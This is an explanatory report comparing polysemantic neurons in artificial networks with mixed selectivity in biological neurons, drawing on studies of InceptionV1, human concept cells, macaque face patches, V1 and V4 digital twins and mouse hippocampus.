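# Why single neurons respond to several unrelated features in brains and artificial networks, and how overcomplete dictionaries separate them

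## What does it mean for a neuron to respond to unrelated features?

Many neurons, in both animal brains and artificial neural networks, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. An artificial neural network is a computer program built from simple units, also called neurons. Training adjusts the connections between these units until the program can do a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neuroscientists have recorded cells across much of the cortex whose firing depends on several variables at once, such as what an animal sees and what it is about to do.

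Neurons that respond to unrelated features make it harder to explain a network by explaining its parts. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection is effectively 25 connections that cannot be considered individually. Mixed responses have also led researchers to suspect that networks hold more features than they have neurons, and to hope that a mathematical procedure can separate those features. Neither idea follows from mixed responses alone. A neuron can respond to several features even in a network that holds very few, and a procedure can return a tidy list of features that the network does not use.

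### Activations and firing rates

An artificial neuron computes one number, its activation, for each input. It multiplies the output of each neuron in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In InceptionV1 that function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Researchers can read the activation of every neuron exactly, for any input.

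A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, carries a running vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, doesn't count the entries of this vector as neurons. It uses the word "neuron" only for values that come straight out of a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately. This distinction determines whether we should expect a unit to have a single meaning.

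A biological neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode near the cell can detect. Experimenters usually count the spikes in a time window and average over repeated trials, because the same stimulus rarely produces the same count twice. The resulting firing rate is the usual counterpart of an activation, but it is a much poorer measurement because it is noisy, recordings cover only a small sample of the cells in an area, and an animal can be shown only a limited number of stimuli.

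### Features, and when two of them are unrelated

In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains a face" or "mentions a dog". Nobody has made this definition fully precise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may use a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. They tentatively chose a third definition, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

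Researchers still do not agree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word is used for single neurons, combinations of neurons and the components of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) clears up some of the confusion by distinguishing the content of a representation (the face) from its vehicle (whatever inside the network stands for the face). In this report, "feature" means the content. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires the vehicle both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. Causal relevance is harder to establish, because an observer can often read a property off a network's activity even though nothing downstream depends on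 it.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Which neurons count as polysemantic therefore depends on which features count as unrelated. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons can be described simply as responding to cutlery. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls such a neuron faceted and contrasts it with one that responds to dice and to poetry, but notes that "shared meaning" is so far a subjective notion. People judge whether features are related using the words they have. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, which is familiar to the eye but has no good name, and says that a network may also learn abstractions completely alien to humans. A neuron that looks polysemantic might be responding to a single feature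 of either kind.

The cat-and-car neuron probably doesn't respond to some subtle element that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues generated images that drive the neuron strongly, and the images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no such element in common.

Whether a neuron counts as responding to unrelated features also depends on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and how finely one distinguishes meanings, according to *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026). In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) observe that neuroscientists tend to call a cell selective if it follows an object's position, even though position breaks down into two coordinates, but mixed if it follows position and context, because those two sound different. They add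 that some apparently selective cells may be mixed cells that nobody has tested on enough variables. No finite set of stimuli can show that a neuron is monosemantic, because an untested stimulus could still reveal a clear second response, which would be enough to show that it is not.

### Neurons as the axes of a space

If we plot the activation of neuron 1 horizontally and that of neuron 2 vertically, every input corresponds to a point in the plane. With a thousand neurons there are a thousand axes, which we can't draw, but the arithmetic is the same. *Feature Visualization* (2017) calls this the activation space, in which single neurons are the axes and combinations of neurons are other directions.

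A network represents a feature linearly if the feature moves the point in one fixed direction, by an amount proportional to the feature's strength. When several features are active, their movements add up:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Here h is the pattern of activity, each f is the strength of a feature, and each w is that feature's direction, written as one number per neuron. The idea that networks represent high-level concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. There is a good deal of evidence for it for some concepts and counterexamples for others.

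Suppose a network has two features, "cat" and "car", and two neurons. If the cat direction is (1, 0) and the car direction is (0, 1), each neuron responds to only one feature, so both are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves cat to (0.71, 0.71) and car to (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's response is then 0.71 to cat and −0.71 to car, and the second neuron's response is 0.71 to both.

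| Image shows | Neuron 1, before | Neuron 2, before | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| a car | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

After the rotation, neuron 2 responds equally to cats and to cars, while neuron 1 rises for cats and falls for cars. Anyone who examined the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic. Yet the network has lost no information. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives the strength of "cat", and subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2 and multiplying by 0.71 gives the strength of "car". There is also no crowding, because the network has as many neurons as features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to make the general point that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of axes, while the angles between feature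 directions do not.

The entries in the table must be changes from some resting level, because one of them is negative and neither a firing rate nor the output of a ReLU can drop below zero. If the resting level were zero and features could only raise activity, two perpendicular directions could not share a neuron, and polysemanticity could not arise in this way.

There is no reason to expect features in the residual stream to lie along the axes. If we rotated all its directions and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the network would compute the same thing. A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately breaks this symmetry, because features that share a neuron can then interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and note that the metabolic energy required for spikes may have a similar effect in brains. A privileged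 basis gives training an incentive to align features with neurons, but other incentives can outweigh it.

A shortage of neurons can outweigh it. If we add a third feature, "dog", to the plane, its direction can't be perpendicular to both of the others, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If "dog" lies along the second axis, at (0, 1), then an image with a cat and no dog still produces a readout of 0.71 along the dog direction. This false signal is called interference. Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons, using directions that are not all at right angles. A set with more directions than neurons is called overcomplete, and three directions for two neurons give a ratio of 1.5.

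Interference does less harm when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, because overlapping features then seldom appear together. Small trained networks, known as toy models, put sparse features into superposition. An overcomplete dictionary is an attempt to list the feature directions of a larger network. Researchers usually learn one with a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network.

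Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that doesn't depend on counting features. It has two conditions: each feature's direction must overlap with that of another feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover all the features' values within a stated error. Two features with overlapping directions among a hundred neurons would qualify, even though there is enough room for their directions not to overlap. The second condition is worth keeping under either definition. A thousand directions can be drawn in a plane, but a network represents the corresponding features only if their values can be recovered.

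Polysemanticity and superposition also require different evidence. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes polysemanticity as local, because a single neuron can demonstrate it, and superposition as global, because demonstrating it requires identifying more features than there are neurons. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but the rotated cats and cars show that neurons can also do this without superposition. Superposition can occur even when each feature is aligned with a single neuron. The same study gives a hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together they represent 200 features, and the network can use the surrounding text to distinguish the two features that share a neuron.

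### Local and distributed codes

The expectation that a neuron should have one meaning comes from neuroscience. For roughly a century, most of the field worked under the neuron doctrine, which treats the single cell as the functional unit of the nervous system. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) cites two discoveries that supported the doctrine, cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches (1959) and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges (1962). In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a strong version of the idea, in which perception rests on the activity of a small number of highly selective cells, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The extreme case is a local code, which has a separate neuron for every item.

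The alternative is a distributed code, in which a pattern across many neurons stands for an item. Geoffrey Hinton discussed units that take part in several representations as early as 1981, and distributed representation became a central idea of connectionist research in that decade. But the term has always been ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with sixteen items, made from four shapes in four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one of them for red triangles. One distributed code separates the independent features by giving each shape and each colour its own neuron, which takes eight neurons. Another numbers the items in binary, which takes four neurons, each active for half of the items. This binary code represents more items than it has neurons, but it works only when items come one at a time. Overlaying the patterns 0011 and 0101 gives 0111, which is the code for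 a different item.

In 1990, Paul Smolensky gave "superposition" a formal meaning that differs from today's. In his sense, a network uses superposition if its representation of two things together is the sum of its representations of each. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a modern image network, where the activity for an elephant plus the activity for a pink ball is close to the activity for a picture of both. Smolensky's definition doesn't depend on the number of features. The rotated cat and car satisfy it with two features on two neurons, so "superposition" in older texts doesn't necessarily mean that a network has more features than neurons.

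The word "polysemantic" came later still. Black and colleagues trace the observation in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on "multifaceted" neurons. The paper's supplement shows a neuron with unrelated facets. A year later, *Feature Visualization* showed a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. It described such cases as "strange mixtures of ideas" and suggested that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues presented the same neuron, unit 55 in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, as polysemantic and proposed superposition as the cause.

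### Polysemanticity and mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists already had their own term, "mixed selectivity", which Mattia Rigotti and colleagues introduced in 2013 for cells in the monkey prefrontal cortex whose responses depend on more than one variable of a task. Suppose a monkey sees a face or a house and must either remember the picture or ignore it. A cell fires 5 spikes per second when the monkey must ignore a house. Changing only the picture to a face adds 10, and changing only the instruction to "remember" adds 5. If the cell fires 20 spikes per second when both change, the effects add up and the mixed selectivity is linear. If it fires 40, or 8, the effect of the picture depends on the instruction, and the mixed selectivity is nonlinear. Vaccari and colleagues use "mixed selectivity" only for the nonlinear kind, because the computational advantages that theorists attribute to mixing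 come from that kind.

Polysemanticity and mixed selectivity overlap but are not the same, although Black and colleagues treat them as synonyms. Both terms apply to a neuron whose activity depends on several things. Polysemanticity concerns properties of the input that seem unrelated, while mixed selectivity concerns combinations of variables, usually task variables, some of which (such as the rule in force or the movement in preparation) are not in the stimulus. A hypothetical cell that fires only for a face the monkey must remember has strongly nonlinear mixed selectivity, yet one could fairly call it monosemantic, because it responds to the single feature "face to remember". The cat-and-car neuron responds to either a cat or a car, without needing both.

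The experiments also differ in how often each feature is present. In a typical laboratory task, every variable has a value on every trial, since there is always some picture and some instruction. Features such as cats and cars are absent from most photographs, and the case for superposition relies on that absence. Shi and colleagues also note that the proposed benefit of mixed selectivity concerns how many dimensions the population's activity spans across task conditions, which is different from how many features can be recovered from a fixed number of neurons. A brain area in which nearly every cell shows mixed selectivity may therefore hold more features than it has cells, or far fewer.

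## What do single neurons in brains respond to?

Some of the most selective neurons ever recorded were found in people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in a patient's brain to find where the seizures start, and while the electrodes are in place, the patient can look at pictures for an experiment. Neuroscientists have made most other single-cell recordings in animals such as monkeys and mice. Across all these recordings, some cells fire in response to a single person, while others change their firing slightly with almost every image.

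### Concept cells in the human temporal lobe

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described recordings from the medial temporal lobe of eight patients. People need this region, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, to form memories of events. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, one cell, now famous as the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", responded to seven different pictures of the actress and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks, animals and so on. The pictures of her differed in pose, clothes and background, so a shared visual detail probably doesn't explain the response. Such neurons, called concept cells, also fire to the written or spoken name of their person or object.

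Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units, of which 132 responded to at least one picture. A unit is a series of spikes that software attributes to one cell, or to a few neighbouring cells it can't separate. If the software merges the spikes of a cell that responds to faces with those of a cell that responds to houses, the result looks like one polysemantic neuron.

A neuron that responds to none of 80 pictures may still respond to hundreds of other things, so the result is only limited evidence of selectivity. Suppose that the neuron responds to a fraction p of everything the patient can recognise, and that the pictures are a random sample of those things. The chance that it responds to none of the 80 is (1 − p)⁸⁰. If p is 1 per cent, this chance is 45 per cent, and it drops below 5 per cent only when p exceeds about 3.7 per cent. If the patient can recognise 10,000 people, places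 and objects, the neuron could therefore respond to about 370 of them and still have a 5 per cent chance of responding to none of the pictures. The lack of response can rule out a neuron that responds to a tenth of what the patient can recognise, but it can't show that the neuron responds to only one thing.

The pictures were not a random sample either. Experimenters first run a screening session to find pictures that make some cell fire, and then test those cells with more pictures of the same person or object. They would rarely find a concept cell without this step, but it limits them to cells whose preferred concept was in the first set. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 also responded to the matching written name: 40 in the amygdala, 31 in the hippocampus and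 15 in the parahippocampal cortex. The study notes that any of its unresponsive units might have qualified if the patient had seen the right concept.

Several of these very selective cells also responded to a second person, landmark or animal. The Aniston neuron did not fire when she was shown next to Brad Pitt but did fire to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, as *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts. *A theory of the brain* lists a neuron that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmark, and another that responded to a spider and a snake but to no other animal. A hippocampal neuron that fired to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her name also fired, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg, according to *An extension of the localist representation theory*.

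The two things are related in each case, so these cells resemble the cutlery neuron more than the cat-and-car neuron. They may respond to a broader concept, or to things the patient associates with each other. But nobody predicted these pairs in advance, and a link between two celebrities is easy to find after the fact.

Researchers also disagree about what the cells that respond to one person's face represent. Cao (2025) contrasts two accounts. In an exemplar-based code, a cell stands for one individual, whatever the picture looks like. In a feature-based code, a cell's firing varies gradually with facial features, which form the axes of a "face space". In a small experiment, a feature-based cell could appear to stand for one individual because nobody else in the set looked similar enough. Responses to written names are evidence against a purely visual explanation, but most of the 314 selective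 units in the 2026 study did not show them.

*Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* treats concept cells as a familiar example of mixed selectivity. A cell that fires only for the combination "female, blonde, actress" counts as nonlinearly mixed even if it stands for a single person. The same is true of the hypothetical cell for a face that the monkey must remember.

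### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex helps an animal keep information in mind and act according to the task at hand. Rigotti and colleagues coined "mixed selectivity" to describe recordings from 237 neurons in this area, in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two of four possible objects, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. In recognition trials it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In recall trials it had to find the two objects in a larger display and look at them in the right order. The 12 ordered pairs and two trial types gave 24 conditions.

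Rigotti and colleagues tested for nonlinear mixing by removing each neuron's average difference in firing between the recognition and recall tasks. If the effects of object and task merely added up, this difference would be the same for every pair of objects, and removing it would leave nothing in the neuron's firing rate to distinguish the tasks. But the researchers could still read the task from the population, so some of the information must have been in nonlinear combinations. They also found that the activity spanned fewer dimensions on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes.

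The usual test for single cells is an analysis of variance. It splits the variation in a cell's firing into an effect of the first variable, an effect of the second, and an interaction, which is whatever the sum of the two effects doesn't explain. A cell with a significant interaction is classed as nonlinear. If both variables have an effect and the interaction is not significant, the cell is classed as linearly mixed.

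Studies that use this test disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, write that features in sensory, decision-making and motor areas are "almost always nonlinearly mixed to some degree". Vaccari and colleagues also state that experiments have found little linear mixing. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, which compared 404 prefrontal and 654 parietal neurons in monkeys, found only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area, though more in the prefrontal cortex. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* found that monkey prefrontal cells that encoded both cue location and reward size mostly combined the two linearly.

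Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "to some degree". With enough trials, an interaction that explains very little of a cell's variation becomes statistically significant, while with few trials a large one can be missed. Papers also define nonlinear mixed selectivity differently. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* introduces it as tuning to several task and behaviour parameters, which would include cells with linear mixed selectivity.

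Whether two variables appear to interact can also depend on the scale used to measure firing rate. A cell might fire 5 spikes per second at rest, 15 when one variable triples its rate, 10 when another doubles it, and 30 when both are present. Adding the separate increases predicts only 20, so the analysis shows an interaction. If we take the logarithm of the firing rate first, the two effects add up exactly and the interaction disappears. An additive cell can also show an interaction merely because its rate can't drop below zero. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) explains that nonlinear mixing lets later brain areas extract information with simple weighted sums, which is the main reason it matters to theorists. Counting significant interactions doesn't measure how much each cell contributes to this.

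### Face cells

Researchers chose the variables in the prefrontal experiments, but it is less clear what the variables are in the visual system. Neuroscientists have argued about this at length for face cells, which are neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. In monkeys, these cells form clusters called face patches in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway.

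In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) asked whether each face cell follows one understandable property of a face. They used recordings from 159 neurons in the anterior medial (AM) face patch of macaques viewing 2,100 photographs of faces. For comparison, they trained an artificial network, a β-VAE, on the same photographs without labels. The network compresses each image into a small set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A penalty, whose strength is β, pushes the numbers to vary independently. After training, the units that hold these numbers tended to follow properties such as age, hairstyle or the presence of a smile.

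The researchers then predicted each neuron's firing from the network's units, using a regression that sets as many weights as possible to zero. A neuron scored high on "alignment" if one unit accounted for nearly all of the prediction. One neuron's firing tracked the unit for gender, and another's tracked the unit for smiling. The β-VAE scored higher than every alternative the team tried, including networks trained to classify images and a handcrafted model of faces. Equally large subsets of the real neurons scored about the same as the β-VAE when the team compared them with the whole population.

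The most informative control replaced the real neurons with artificial ones, each a weighted sum of the recorded responses. Such sums can preserve the information while changing the axes, as in the rotated cat-and-car example. Alignment dropped sharply with the artificial neurons, so the original match depended on the axes of the individual cells and not just on information somewhere in the population. This is evidence against the idea that single face cells are arbitrary mixtures.

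It is less certain how closely each cell matches a single feature that people would recognise. When 300 people chose labels for the 11 units of one β-VAE from a list of 17 options, an average of 32 per cent agreed on the same label, against about 12 per cent by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9 per cent for the least clear unit to 70.5 per cent for the clearest. More importantly, the monkeys saw only faces, so a cell that responds to smiles might respond to something else in a set of chairs.

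In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) showed macaques hundreds of objects other than faces. Cells in and around the face patches responded more to some of these objects than to others, and this pattern predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. Colour and simple shape did not explain the relationship. The responses to objects also provided information about a cell's tuning that responses to faces alone did not. Other experimenters have synthesised images that drive face cells strongly but look clearly different from real faces. On this view, a face cell responds to general visual properties that are abundant in faces.

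The two results are compatible if a face cell handles faces and other objects differently, and recordings in macaques suggest that it does. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded 310 visually responsive cells in the face patch ML (middle lateral) and 153 in AM while the monkeys viewed 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each image with 60 numbers taken from an image-recognition network. They then calculated each cell's preferred axis, the direction in this 60-dimensional space along which its firing increased, once with the faces and once with the objects. If the cell used one general code, the two axes should agree.

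Averaged over the whole response, the axes for faces and objects were practically unrelated. But when the response was divided into 20-millisecond windows, the axes were aligned at first, between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. During this period, the cells used the same general code for faces and objects, and both axes pointed towards the faces. Then the axis for faces changed direction, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In 62 per cent of the ML cells that the team analysed for this change, the tuning to faces clearly reversed along the two main dimensions of the space. The cells also became sensitive to finer facial detail, which made it easier to reconstruct from their activity which face the monkey had seen.

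The team also ran the analysis on units of the artificial network, which have a single axis by construction. Their face and object axes came out correlated, so the method alone does not create the divergence. The neural result supports Vinken and colleagues for the first part of the response and leaves room for a face-specific code in the later part. Higgins and colleagues used average spike rates, which blend the two periods. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, Grace Lindsay of New York University argues for abandoning strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has a fixed response to select stimuli. Changes in tuning over time also complicate the question of mixed responses, because a cell that follows one property at any given moment can seem to respond to several when an experimenter averages its activity over time.

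### Excitation by one feature, suppression by another

Every experiment so far depended on a limited set of pictures. Researchers can get around this limit with a digital twin, an artificial network fitted to recorded neurons until it predicts how each of them responds to images not used in the fitting. All the neurons share the twin's core, a network already trained to classify photographs, which turns an image into a large set of visual measurements. Each neuron has its own readout, which combines these measurements into a predicted firing rate. Once the twin predicts well enough, researchers can use it to screen more than a million images, far more than a monkey could view. They can also adjust an image pixel by pixel to maximize or minimize the predicted response.

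Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, built twins for 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 neurons in V4, an intermediate one. For each area, they recorded from two macaques, which viewed 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session. They kept only neurons whose predicted responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with the average recorded responses, which left 98 per cent of the V1 neurons and 52 per cent of the V4 neurons.

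For each remaining neuron, they ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response. Sparse neurons stayed near their resting rate for nearly all images and fired strongly for a few. Most textbook accounts of vision describe neurons of this kind. Neurons at the other extreme had a higher resting rate and fired above it for some images and below it for others. The neurons in both areas formed a continuum between these extremes, and the team's cutoff between "sparse" and "non-sparse" is a matter of convenience.

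In the non-sparse neurons, the images at the bottom of the ranking were as similar to one another as those at the top. A V4 neuron might fire most for one combination of curves and colours and fall below its resting rate for a particular texture. The team calls this dual-feature selectivity. They found no consistent relationship, such as opposite orientations, between the feature that excited a neuron and the one that suppressed it. Features that excited one neuron often suppressed others, and images chosen for one monkey's neurons also strongly affected the other monkey's neurons. Recordings from three visual areas in eight mice gave similar results.

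Neuron 1 in the rotated cat-and-car example behaves this way, with activity that rises for cats and falls for cars. A neuron can do this only if its resting rate is above zero, as it was in the recorded neurons. If the two features are unrelated, dual-feature neurons are the closest counterpart in these recordings to polysemantic neurons. But someone who looked only at what excites them would think each one responded to a single feature.

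To test how much of a V4 neuron's behaviour the two features explain, the researchers placed 200,000 images on a map according to their similarity to the neuron's most and least exciting images. Position on this map accounted for an average of 23 per cent of the variation in the predicted activity of non-sparse neurons, compared with 4 per cent when random images replaced the two extremes. Both features therefore matter, but most of the variation either has some other source or isn't captured by the similarity measure.

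The suppression also appears in the recordings. Among the test images that the monkeys saw, those that the twin ranked lowest for a non-sparse neuron tended to push its recorded rate below the resting level. But the monkeys never saw most of the 1.2 million photographs, so the extremes of that ranking remain predictions. One reviewer of the study objected that the model fails to capture about half of the V4 neurons, which could cast doubt on the results there. Franke and colleagues attributed this failure to the greater complexity of V4 and to missing context. The reviewer also pointed out that earlier work had shown selective suppression by natural images, and doubted that the new term was a major conceptual advance. Franke and colleagues added a reference to that work and argued that their contribution is a broader principle, that the features that excite an area's neurons and the features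 that suppress them come from a common set.

### Describing neurons in words

Judging whether a V4 neuron's preferred images share one feature depends partly on whether anyone can name that feature. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated the naming for 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons from the same collection of macaque recordings. For each neuron, they took the 15 photographs with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, described each photograph in detail and condensed the descriptions into two short hypotheses, one about what excites the neuron and one about what suppresses it. An image generator made new pictures from each hypothesis, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

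In V4, pictures based on the exciting feature drove 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, while random photographs did so for about 10 per cent. Pictures based on the suppressing feature pushed 97.6 per cent of neurons below the 5th percentile. In V1, the exciting descriptions worked about as well, but the suppressing ones worked for only 56 per cent of neurons, perhaps because language has few words for such fine patterns.

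These figures show that a short description is often enough to produce a picture that excites the neuron in the model, but not that the description is complete. The top 15 photographs are about one in 80,000 of those screened, and a second, weaker preference could appear only in lower-ranked ones. The twin both selected the photographs and judged the new pictures, so an error in the twin could affect both steps. New recordings from the monkeys would settle this, but the study included none. The researchers also adjusted the position, size and orientation of each picture to suit the neuron, which the description does not specify.

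### How correlated behaviour can imitate mixed selectivity

When an animal moves freely, its behaviour can correlate with its location, so a neuron that responds to only one can appear to respond to both. Experiments with controlled pictures avoid this problem. Suppose a mouse's neuron fires 10 times per second when the mouse runs and twice per second when it rests, and nothing else affects it. If the mouse runs for 80 per cent of its time in the middle of a box but only 20 per cent of its time along the walls, the neuron averages 8.4 spikes per second in the middle and 3.6 along the walls. An experimenter who tested running and location separately would wrongly report mixed selectivity. Comparing only the periods when the mouse runs would reveal the mistake, because the rate is then 10 in both places.

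Mutual information generalizes this comparison. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another, and is zero only if the two are independent. Conditional mutual information measures the same reduction when we already know a third variable. In the example, location and firing share information, but the amount falls to zero once we know whether the mouse is running.

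Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, applied this idea to CA1, a part of the hippocampus, in 16 mice exploring an open space. They used calcium imaging, in which a cell glows more brightly after it fires. The method records many cells at once, but the glow fades slowly, which can produce spurious correlations with slowly changing behaviour. To avoid these, the team repeatedly shifted each recording in time relative to the behaviour and accepted only relationships far stronger than those in the shifted data. In simulations, most of the relationships detected by standard tests that ignored the slow fading were false.

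Of the recorded neurons, 25.8 per cent were selective for at least one of 17 behavioural variables, such as position, speed, head direction, rearing or contact with an object. At first, 1,480 neurons appeared selective for two or more variables, but 868 remained after the team accounted for correlations between the variables. Correlated behaviour therefore explained 41.4 per cent of the apparent mixed selectivity. Neurons were counted per session, so the same cell can be counted more than once.

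Most of that reduction came from rules the team had fixed in advance for variables that overlap by definition or nearly so, rather than from conditional mutual information. Freezing, for instance, is a form of rest, and a neuron selective for position will often appear selective for the corner that contains its preferred position. Only 260 pairs of related variables needed the conditional mutual information test, and both selectivities survived in 92.7 per cent of them. The figure of 41.4 per cent therefore depends heavily on which variables the experimenters chose to list, because fewer overlapping labels would have left less to remove.

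Many of the remaining neurons probably have real mixed selectivity. They made up 11.2 per cent of the selective cells, while 4.5 per cent of simulated neurons with a single preference came out as multiply selective under the same procedure. The 11.2 per cent could still be too high, because the procedure corrects only for measured behaviour and can miss relationships that unfold over several seconds. It could also be too low, because calcium imaging tends to show less mixed selectivity than electrodes do, and the researchers did not count a neuron as selective if its activity dropped during a behaviour. They would therefore have counted a hippocampal cell that one behaviour excites and another suppresses as having one preference.

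The same confound can affect experiments with trained monkeys. Rigotti and colleagues combined every pair of objects with both tasks so that those variables would not be correlated. But a monkey could still move differently in recognition and recall trials, and Pospelov and colleagues point to evidence that such uninstructed movements account for a substantial part of activity across the cortex.

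### How common is each kind of neuron?

The share of neurons with more than one response varies widely between areas, but so does the meaning of "response":

| Area | Selective neurons | Neurons with more than one response |
|---|---|---|
| Human medial temporal lobe | 132 of 993 units responded to at least one picture | Individual cases, mostly with related concepts |
| Macaque face patches | 54.5% of cells in ML and 51.6% in AM clearly preferred faces | 62% of analysed cells in ML and 57% in AM reversed their tuning to faces during the response |
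| Macaque V1 | Nearly all followed visual features | 315 of 443 well-predicted cells were non-sparse, most of them with distinct exciting and suppressing features |
| Macaque V4 | About half were predictable enough to analyse | 168 of 205 well-predicted cells were non-sparse, with distinct exciting and suppressing features |
| Macaque prefrontal cortex | Depends on the task | Mixed cells are common, but studies disagree on how many are nonlinear |
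| Mouse hippocampus (CA1) | 25.8% for at least one of 17 variables | 11.2% of the selective cells |

Very selective cells are easiest to find in the human medial temporal lobe, although even there only a minority of units respond to at least one picture in a typical set. Most of the V1 and V4 cells that a digital twin can predict have graded responses that go both up and down. The share of all V4 cells that respond this way could be quite different, because the 189 cells that the twin could not predict may respond differently. Mixing of task variables is best documented in the prefrontal cortex, where experimenters have looked for it most deliberately. It was relatively rare in the hippocampus of freely moving mice, but that analysis was strict and covered only behaviour.

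Differences in method could produce much of this pattern. Nobody has shown the pictures from the human experiments to prefrontal cells while also varying the task, or screened hippocampal cells with a million stimuli. The studies also offer few clear examples of a neuron excited by two unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 neuron excited by both cats and cars. The human cells with two preferences mostly responded to related things, and the visual cells were excited by one feature and suppressed by another.

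## What do single neurons in artificial networks respond to?

Artificial neurons are much easier to study than biological ones because a researcher can run a network on a million photographs and then switch a neuron off to see what changes. Even so, the share of neurons that seem to have a single meaning depends heavily on how researchers test for it.

In image models, researchers usually study channels rather than single neurons. Most of these models are convolutional networks, which apply the same set of weights at every position in an image to produce a grid of activations, called a channel. Researchers treat the channel as one unit, often by averaging its activations. A channel that detects wheels therefore responds to a wheel anywhere in the image.

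### How researchers examine a unit

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These images show examples of what activates it, but they can mislead about which feature causes the response. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives the example of a unit whose top images all show planes in the sky. The unit might respond to planes anywhere, or only to planes in the sky.

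Researchers can also synthesise an image that excites the unit. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats this many times. Olah and colleagues note that this establishes a causal link, because everything in the finished image is there to make the unit fire more. But the images can be abstract, show only a few of the patterns that excite the unit, and differ from one run to the next. In experiments, real photographs have helped people predict a unit's behaviour better than synthesised images.

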